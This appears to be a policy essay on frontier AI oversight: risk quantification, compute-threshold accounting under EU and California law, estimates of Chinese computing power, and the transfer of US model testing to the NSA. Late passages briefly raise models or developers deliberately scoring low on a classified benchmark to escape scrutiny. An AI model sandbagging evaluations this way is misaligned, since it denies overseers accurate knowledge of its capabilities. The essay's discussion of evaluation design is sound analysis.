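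Jackson and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith. They cite NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, which let companies report information they hesitated to share with their regulator. Such protection would have to be narrow. A law could bar plaintiffs from using an honest estimate as proof of fault but still let them sue over what the company did after making it. Otherwise, a company could estimate a severe risk, report it, and release the model without fear of being sued.

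### Why quantify anyway

Replacing these uncertain inputs with words would not remove the disagreement. If a company calls an increase in risk insignificant and a regulator calls it significant, their estimates may differ by $140 million, or they may only be using "significant" differently. Once they write out their inputs, they can see that they disagree most about the success rate, by a factor of three, and least about the damage, by a factor of two. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their uncertain figures.

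Errors are also easier to notice in numerical predictions than in vague ones, because a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten, and consistent records show no increase, somebody has to revise the model.

Researchers can test some of the inputs before any harm occurs by giving an AI model to one group of volunteers but not another and comparing how often each group completes a task. Testing the whole attack this way would take about 1,800 attempts in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 10 to 13 percent. But AI may make a much larger difference to a single step, such as writing malicious software. If it raises success at that step from 30 to 60 percent, about 40 attempts in each group would be enough.

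The two sides may agree on what to do before they agree on the risk. Suppose a safeguard would halve the rise in the success rate, saving $75 million a year by the regulator's estimate and $5 million by the company's. If it costs $3 million a year, it is worthwhile by both estimates. If it costs $20 million, it is worthwhile only by the regulator's, and the success rate is the best place to start resolving the disagreement.

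## Counting computing power: legal thresholds and national estimates

A company and a regulator may disagree by a factor of three about the chance that an attack succeeds. They should agree much more closely on how many operations it took to train the model, because the company can calculate that from its own records. European and Californian lawmakers therefore use training compute to decide which developers must assess severe risks. Governments also estimate a rival country's computing power to judge how far behind it is, but they can't see the rival's records and have to rely on satellite photographs and guesses about factories.

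### Why lawmakers chose compute

Researchers have found that models trained with more computing power generally perform better, and that the improvement is regular enough to predict. Developers can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, gives other reasons for using compute in law. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing the model. Training with more compute also costs more, so legal duties based on compute fall on the developers with the most money.

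The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

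The developer of a model above the compute threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and meet the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot escape classification by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but then the Commission bears the burden of proof.

### Two ways to count

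A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterward. This gives the first formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second formula starts from the hardware:

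training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run actually achieves.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. The hardware formula gives the same total for 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 104 days. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations, because a large difference between them suggests an error or an omission.

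Utilization is the easiest number to get wrong. If 5,000 of those chips run for 60 days, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 38 percent utilization and 1.04 × 10^25 at 40 percent, so a difference of two percentage points puts the model over the European threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure was slightly above 10^25.

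The first formula can produce a much larger error, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those add to the computation. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds. The correct figure, based on the active parameters alone, is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both.

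### What to include

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. California's SB 53 counts the computing power used in all these stages. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The counting rule doesn't mention synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model.

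The European Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing used for all 100. It may leave out testing, failed experiments, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generated 3 trillion of them. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the parameters don't have to be adjusted. Suppose also that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

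| What the accountant includes | Running total (FLOP) | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Private synthetic data | 1.18 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training of the parent model | 4.78 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the final European guidelines, the count stops at the third row. If the company publishes the synthetic data, the total drops to the figure in the second row and the model falls below the threshold, even though the model itself is the same. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the Commission's earlier draft also counted the parent model's compute.

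If a company distills one large model into twenty small ones, counting the parent model's training compute toward each would put all twenty over the threshold, even those that can do little. That is a reason to exclude it, but much of a distilled model's ability comes from its parent. The guidelines count earlier training when a developer merges another model's parameters into its own or uses them as a starting point, but mostly not when a developer trains a model to copy another's behavior.

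The rules for modifying someone else's model also changed. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, added the original model's compute to the modification's. If a small firm used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model that had taken 9.9 × 10^24 to train, the total would pass 10^25 and the firm would take on all the systemic-risk duties. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that this could discourage even minor safety improvements.

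The final version dropped the sum. An outside developer now normally becomes responsible only if its modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model. This solves the small firm's problem but leaves a gap. If an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total exceeds the threshold, but the modification is only 28 percent of the original, so no one has systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model. If the original developer did the same training, the duties would apply.

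The submission also asked the Commission to stop counting synthetic data and to raise the threshold to 10^26, but the Commission did neither in the final guidelines. Other organizations commented on the draft too, so it is hard to say who persuaded the Commission to drop the sum. The dispute resembles the one over the price of nuclear carriers, in which each side could change the figure by choosing which costs to include.

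### How well compute tracks capability

When the EU drafted its law, the main training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Epoch AI argues that training compute has become a steadily less reliable measure as developers have turned to distillation, synthetic data and training for step-by-step reasoning. Erben and colleagues agree, and add that some models now improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, which training compute does not count.

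Better methods also let developers get the same capability from less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below even the European threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train unremarkable models that exceed the thresholds. A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of unimportant models while missing some important ones.

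The European Commission already faces the second problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators should use them to find the leading models, not to measure a fixed level of danger. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. Efficiency gains matter less for this purpose, since the leading companies tend to have both the best methods and the most chips. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. One option is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it rises as training runs grow. The AI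 Office's evaluation unit is also small, which is a practical reason to keep the list short.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold for another reason, to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, also supported a revision, so the change is not simply a favor to industry.

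Models could instead be classified by what they can do. The lobbying submission preferred this in principle, but conceded that standard tests go out of date quickly and that compute was the most suitable number for now. Compute seems right for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a much weaker reason for exempting a model, because a small distilled model may be dangerous too. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and leaves them to future legislation. Europe's power to designate models below its compute threshold is a better answer, but it works only if someone notices those models.

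### Estimates of Chinese computing power

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the argument over these export controls depends partly on how much computing power China has without them. Analysts usually convert chips into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. 8-bit numbers are short and imprecise, and chips can process them quickly.

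Official Chinese figures for computing power are hard to convert into chip counts. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the government's target for national capacity in 2025 as 300 exaFLOPS, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second, on 32-bit numbers. An H100 does about 67 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. The same chip is about thirty times as fast on 8-bit numbers, so using that speed by mistake would give only 150,000. The figure is also a target for all of the country's computing, not a count of AI chips in use.

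Independent analysts instead use buildings to estimate computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on November 6, 2026, estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The analysts used satellite images to date each building's completion and estimate its cooling capacity. They judged a building to be running when colored smears on the images showed that its cooling tower fans were turning. They took the remaining information from company statements and reports about Huawei's chips.

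Some inputs can't be seen from above. For example, Epoch AI assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were full and fall to about 53,000 if half were.

Even at the central estimate, Horinger could reach California's 10^26 threshold in about five weeks if all its chips worked on one training run at 40 percent utilization, or in about ten weeks at 20 percent. The lower utilization rate may be more realistic, because Chinese chips run on software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. However, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic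 chips.

Supporters and opponents of export controls can both use the Horinger estimate. Supporters can argue that the controls are working because the site had the equivalent of only 81,000 H100s almost three years after builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Opponents can argue that China is building its own supply anyway, since the site's computing power grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100 equivalents between June 2025 and August 2026.

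Estimates of chip production favor supporters of the controls more clearly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. It also says that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If these figures are right, the sales would matter a great deal and the controls should stay.

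Epoch AI reached a similar result from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Nvidia's output would be about 100 times Huawei's. If Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

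The main objection is that these comparisons are between individual chips. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao argues that Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking very large numbers of them with fast optical networks and shared memory. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from selling to China. Better networks could raise utilization, but if Huawei doubled its utilization and Nvidia's customers did not improve theirs, a gap of 100 to 1 would shrink only to 50 to 1. Liao's argument is stronger for a single training run, which needs one large, well-connected site, than for a country's total supply of computing power.

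A low estimate doesn't necessarily support controls, either. Someone who wants to sell chips could use it to argue that China is too far behind to pose much danger, and someone who wants tighter controls could use a high estimate to argue that chips are getting past the present ones. The two sides would first have to agree on how much Chinese computing power the United States should accept, and the estimates do little to settle that.

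### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite about six weeks later. They could estimate how many missiles Soviet factories might build but could not see how many the Soviets had deployed. In November 1959 Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, predicted about 250 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The Air Force was asking for more missiles of its own, and predicting a large Soviet force helped its case.

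The CIA's director issued joint estimates for all the intelligence agencies. The estimate of early 1960 was close to Walsh's figure, but the later ones were much lower:

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers, mid-to-late 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1959 | Air Force intelligence | 185 (of 250 in all) |
| Early 1960 | Joint estimate | 140 to 200 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | 50 to 100 |
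| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10 to 25 |
| Later count | Historians | 4 |

The Air Force figure was more than 40 times too high and the joint estimate of early 1960 at least 35 times, so the Air Force's interest in a high number can't explain the whole error. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* argues that they contributed to the crisis without causing it. But the agency had its own reputation to defend. British analysts working from much the same raw intelligence made better estimates of the long-range missiles because they started from different assumptions, though their estimates of shorter-range missiles were poor.

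The dispute continued because President Eisenhower would not show his opponents the U-2 spy plane photographs that gave him good reason to doubt the missile gap, and few people believed his assurances. John Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election.

Photographs from Corona, the first American photographic satellites, ended the argument. The launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large and easy to spot, but according to Military Wiki, McNamara and his deputy Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, found none when they went through the photographs themselves in January 1961. McNamara said in February that there was no sign of a large Soviet build-up. The agencies took longer to accept this, and their June estimate was still cautious. According to Weapons and Warfare, analysts did not change their figures at once because the new material, including reports from the Soviet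 officer and spy Oleg Penkovsky, clashed too much with their expectations.

As more flights found no launchers, it became harder to argue that the satellites had missed them. Suppose the Soviet Union had a dozen missile sites scattered at random, and the satellites had taken clear pictures of half the places where a site might be. The chance of missing all twelve would be about 1 in 4,000, compared with 1 in 2 if there were only one site. The photographs could therefore rule out a large force well before they could give an exact count of a small one. This is consistent with a September estimate that was still too high, but by far less than earlier ones.

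Better evidence settled how many missiles the Soviets had but did little to settle how many the United States should build. McNamara still recommended 1,000 Minutemen in the same month as the new estimate.

### What could settle a dispute over compute

Satellites can do part of the same job for data centers. A site that uses 170 megawatts needs cooling towers and power lines that are hard to hide, so photographs can make claims of many secret giant sites implausible. Anyone can inspect commercial images, which is another advantage over Corona's. Epoch AI publishes its images and calculations, so a critic who doubts the 76 percent occupancy rate can substitute another number.

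But unlike an R-7 launcher, which had one obvious purpose, a data center may be training a new model, answering users' questions or standing half empty. Analysts also can't identify the chips inside from power alone. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 170 megawatts could run about 120,000 of them, about 50% more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's less efficient chips. A country can also spread its chips over many ordinary-looking buildings or rent them abroad.

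Analysts can narrow the range by combining photographs with production data. Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and cooling limits how many it can run in one place. If the two methods gave very different totals, smuggled or stockpiled chips could explain the difference. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, and a government could check its estimate by applying the same test to a rival's models. But distillation weakens this test, because a good model may owe its performance to someone else's training run.

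The best evidence of how chips are used is in the records of the companies that run them. ChinaTalk favors "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, that would require cloud companies to identify who rents large amounts of computing power. Erben and colleagues also list this measure and legal protection for employees who report undeclared training runs, but warn that cloud companies may resist disclosing clients' confidential information. Such rules could reveal Chinese developers who rent chips from American companies, but they would not apply to Huawei's own buildings in Inner Mongolia.

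## Who tests AI models in the US government

Analysts can estimate a rival's computing power from photographs, but learning what an AI model can do requires testing it. At the start of 2026, a small office in the Commerce Department did most of this testing for the US government. By the end of the year, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic spying agency, had the deciding role, and the Commerce office had stopped publishing its results. The White House had good reasons to keep part of the testing secret, but it has withheld much more than those reasons seem to require.

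### The Commerce Department's testing office

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Lutnick complained at the time about regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

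CAISI could not order a company to hand over a model, so it relied on voluntary agreements. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

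The NSA was already among the agencies that joined the office in testing models for national security risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the office was small. The Associated Press put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had roughly 30 employees, a third as many as the British office, according to Gold in CNN's *‘It feels like early COVID’* (August 2026).

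### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) praised this work for showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

A report on a security flaw in a Chinese model can tell buyers something they would want to know and also serve as trade policy by steering them toward American products. Because CAISI had instructions both to measure AI systems and to promote American innovation, outsiders had reason to wonder which comparisons it chose to make and whether it would have publicized a Chinese lead as readily.

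The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured gap between two models. Suppose a tester sends 100 malicious instructions to an American model through its developer's service, which filters requests, and the model follows 5 of them. A Chinese model, downloaded and run without filters, follows 40. With the same filters on both, the figures might be 5 and 12. The larger gap is relevant to a business that would use each model as it comes, and the smaller one to a business that would add its own protection. A report that gave only one gap would be accurate but could mislead.

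Readers had some protection against this because DeepSeek's models are open, so an outside laboratory could test the same model and publish a different result. But it could not correct for reports that CAISI decided not to write.

Members of both parties wanted the reports partly because of the competition with China. Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, complained in August that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on content manipulation in Chinese AI. This is evidence of how politicians used the reports, but it doesn't show whether CAISI's staff slanted them. Neither letter contains a challenge to the reports' accuracy.

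### The struggle before the order

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. The next month, CAISI's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website a few days after it was published. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign.

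The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" among the Commerce Department, national security officials, and aides who opposed any regulation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. On May 21 Trump abruptly cancelled the signing of an order that would have given CAISI a formal mandate, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI.

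The immediate cause of alarm was Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. An agency that breaks into foreign computers understands how valuable such a discovery is, so the national security officials had a reason for their position besides any desire for more power.

### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Section 3 required the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to set up a testing system within sixty days. They had to consult several White House officials and, through NIST, the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI.

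The three agencies had to build a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

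The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The disclaimer doesn't limit agencies' other powers. That same month, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. The order's final section says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can refuse to take part, but it can't rely on the order to challenge the judgment in court.

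### "Such a determination"

The most important sentence in Section 3 leaves unclear whether the director of the NSA sets the threshold for covered models or decides which models have crossed it. The order directs the three agencies to determine the threshold at which a model should be designated as covered, and to share assessments with developers as appropriate. It then states, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA".

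Suppose five models score 55, 62, 68, 74 and 81 out of 100 on the benchmark. A director could set the threshold at 60 and cover four models, or at 80 and cover one. Once the threshold is set, though, applying it mostly means comparing numbers, which CAISI's staff could do as well as anyone.

Suppose the three agencies have jointly set the threshold at 70, and the director decides which models to designate. The director can't change the threshold but has considerable discretion over a model that scored 68. The same model might score 74 with better tools or more attempts at each task. The director could designate it on that basis, and might not designate a rival company's similar model.

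The grammar slightly favors the threshold, because that is the only thing the preceding sentence tells anyone to "determine." But on that reading, the order assigns a decision to three agencies and then immediately gives it to the head of one. Designating models is a more natural job for a single official. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, read it that way, with the three agencies setting the threshold and the director applying it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also says the NSA decides when a system reaches the threshold.

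Budd found a third meaning, that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. This reading is also possible because sharing is the last thing mentioned before the disputed sentence. It would give the director control over what companies learn about their own results, but not necessarily over the results themselves.

The Commerce Department is at a disadvantage under either reading. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials about "such a determination", but does not have to consult Commerce. The agencies may have settled which reading is right in the framework they wrote that summer, but they haven't published the framework.

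### The halt to reports and the unpublished framework

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI could still test models for internal use. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gold later reported that the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and had kept it out of meetings between agencies.

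The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not release the framework, although only the tests and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three unnamed people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would leave DeepSeek's models outside the new reviews just after CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports on them.

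More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. As Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy favored the largest companies because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. If the reported exemption is real, many open-source developers have less to fear from the framework than they might think. But they can't rely on an exemption that nobody has confirmed, and it wouldn't help small companies with closed models.

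In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. A practical argument for this is that nobody can know which models exceed a threshold without also testing some that fall below it. But a program that examined every model would be much larger than the one in the order, which provides for access only to covered models.

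### The records lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to many government records. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, TechRadar's Craig Hale (2026) reported the group's allegation that secrecy could conceal corruption. The government responded within weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, AI researcher and industry critic Gary Marcus (2026) found little in the pages except the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, science adviser Michael Kratsios and chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

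In September the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. But in early November Cairncross's office declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law lets agencies withhold classified records and, in some cases, records of internal deliberation. A secret benchmark can't by itself justify withholding an unclassified framework, especially one the government has already shown to the companies it would review.

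No one has produced evidence of corruption. The plaintiffs' better argument is that outsiders couldn't detect it. If the NSA designated one company's model but not a similar one from a company with allies in the White House, neither the public nor most competitors could tell.

### The testing office moves toward the White House

By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the White House then planned to move three senior CAISSI officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months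 earlier to help manage the office, so the department may not have resisted at every stage.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. The office also had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. Burns's successor, Chris Falls, had left after a few months. The Associated Press reported that Falls resigned, while Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Falls out.

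If the President formally transferred CAISSI, some document would establish who could approve, change or suppress its findings. An informal arrangement has the disadvantage of leaving this unspecified. CAISSI remains a Commerce Department office on paper, while Cairncross, who had helped stop its public reports, could become one of its two supervisors in practice.

Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that working closer to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The office would benefit from both, since it has $10 million a year and no power over companies. Critics feared that officials would alter or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Supporters and critics could both be right, because the President's attention would give the office more influence and more reason to worry about what he wants to hear.

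### Reasons for secrecy

Merve Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark. An adversary who saw the tests could work out which attack methods the government can and can't detect. A published test would also tempt developers to train their models to score well on it, or badly if a low score meant less government attention.

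A case that became public in December strengthens the argument for secrecy. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Commerce office that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it isn't clear that all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. OpenAI and Anthropic later announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said these posed no immediate threat. Publishing the details in the summer would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems.

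VandeHei thinks only the NSA has the people and skills to test the best models and handle such a crisis. But some of Gold's sources thought only CAISI had the right staff for testing, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. Each side may be right about a different part of the job, since the NSA knows more about breaking codes and CAISI had more experience working with AI companies.

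VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". This is hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims mandatory approval. The companies may have agreed voluntarily, or out of fear of what the government would do if they refused. VandeHei does not name the models or give the legal basis for stopping them.

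The case for secrecy is strongest for individual tests and any weaknesses they uncover, weaker for the threshold, and weakest for the procedure. The government could, without revealing any tests, publish who makes each decision, how long a review takes, how a company can object, and how many models it has tested and designated. Protecting methods of attack also doesn't explain the refusal to publish findings on content manipulation in Chinese models.

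### Control of the test

Four questions helped explain who gained from the Pentagon's calculations, and they apply here too.

| Question | CAISI before June 2026 | Under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criterion? | CAISI's staff | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, or the NSA director alone |
| Who holds the data? | The companies and CAISI | The companies and the reviewing agencies |
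| Who must prove the case? | Nobody, since CAISI could not stop a release | Nobody on paper, but possibly the company in practice |
| Who may check the work? | Anyone, when CAISI published a report on an open model | Mainly officials with clearances |

The biggest change is in who may check the NSA's assessments. Hickok observes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Even a developer's staff may not learn how the NSA judged their model if they lack clearances. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and provides no new money for the work.

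Who has the burden of proof is less clear. Section 3 doesn't require a company to prove anything. But if officials can in practice get a model pulled back, the company has to persuade them that the model is safe, perhaps without seeing the test it failed, whereas the military services under McNamara received the calculations they had to answer.

The agencies were clearly rivals, but the evidence is uneven. Anyone can confirm that the May announcement disappeared, that the order gives Commerce only a consulting role, and that the government blacked out most of the records it released. Reports of the "knife fight", the proposed intelligence center and CAISI's exclusion from meetings come from unnamed sources, though several news organizations independently described a similar struggle. The claim that anyone designed the benchmark to take testing away from Commerce is an inference.

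Some facts count against that inference. The NSA and CAISI had tested models together before the order, and companies still took their encryption findings to both. Mythos would have worried security officials even if no department had wanted more authority. But it is hard to explain how keeping CAISI out of meetings within the government would keep secrets from China. Most likely, a real danger strengthened officials who already wanted control of testing, and they then restricted CAISI more than the danger required.

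The President gave the NSA its authority before the benchmark existed, so the NSA didn't have to win it by producing a better analysis, whereas McNamara's Office of Systems Analysis often had to. The benchmark could still become a bureaucratic weapon later if the NSA uses secret scores to overrule other agencies or a company.

### An assessor with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order doesn't make clear whether the director has both powers. But the objection mostly applies under narrower readings of the order too, because the agencies that build the benchmark would still be the only ones to check it.

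The article proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. They work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

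This would let an assessor criticize the benchmark without publishing it. The assessor could test whether two teams give the same model similar scores, whether a model can deliberately score low, and whether the threshold separates models that are dangerous in practice from those that aren't.

The weakness is that these centers depend on the Pentagon for money, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Honest criticism is still possible. RAND was an Air Force contractor when two of its economists described how badly the services planned. But an assessor would be safer if its contract protected it from losing work over an unwelcome finding, and if it could report to Congress as well as to the agency it assesses.

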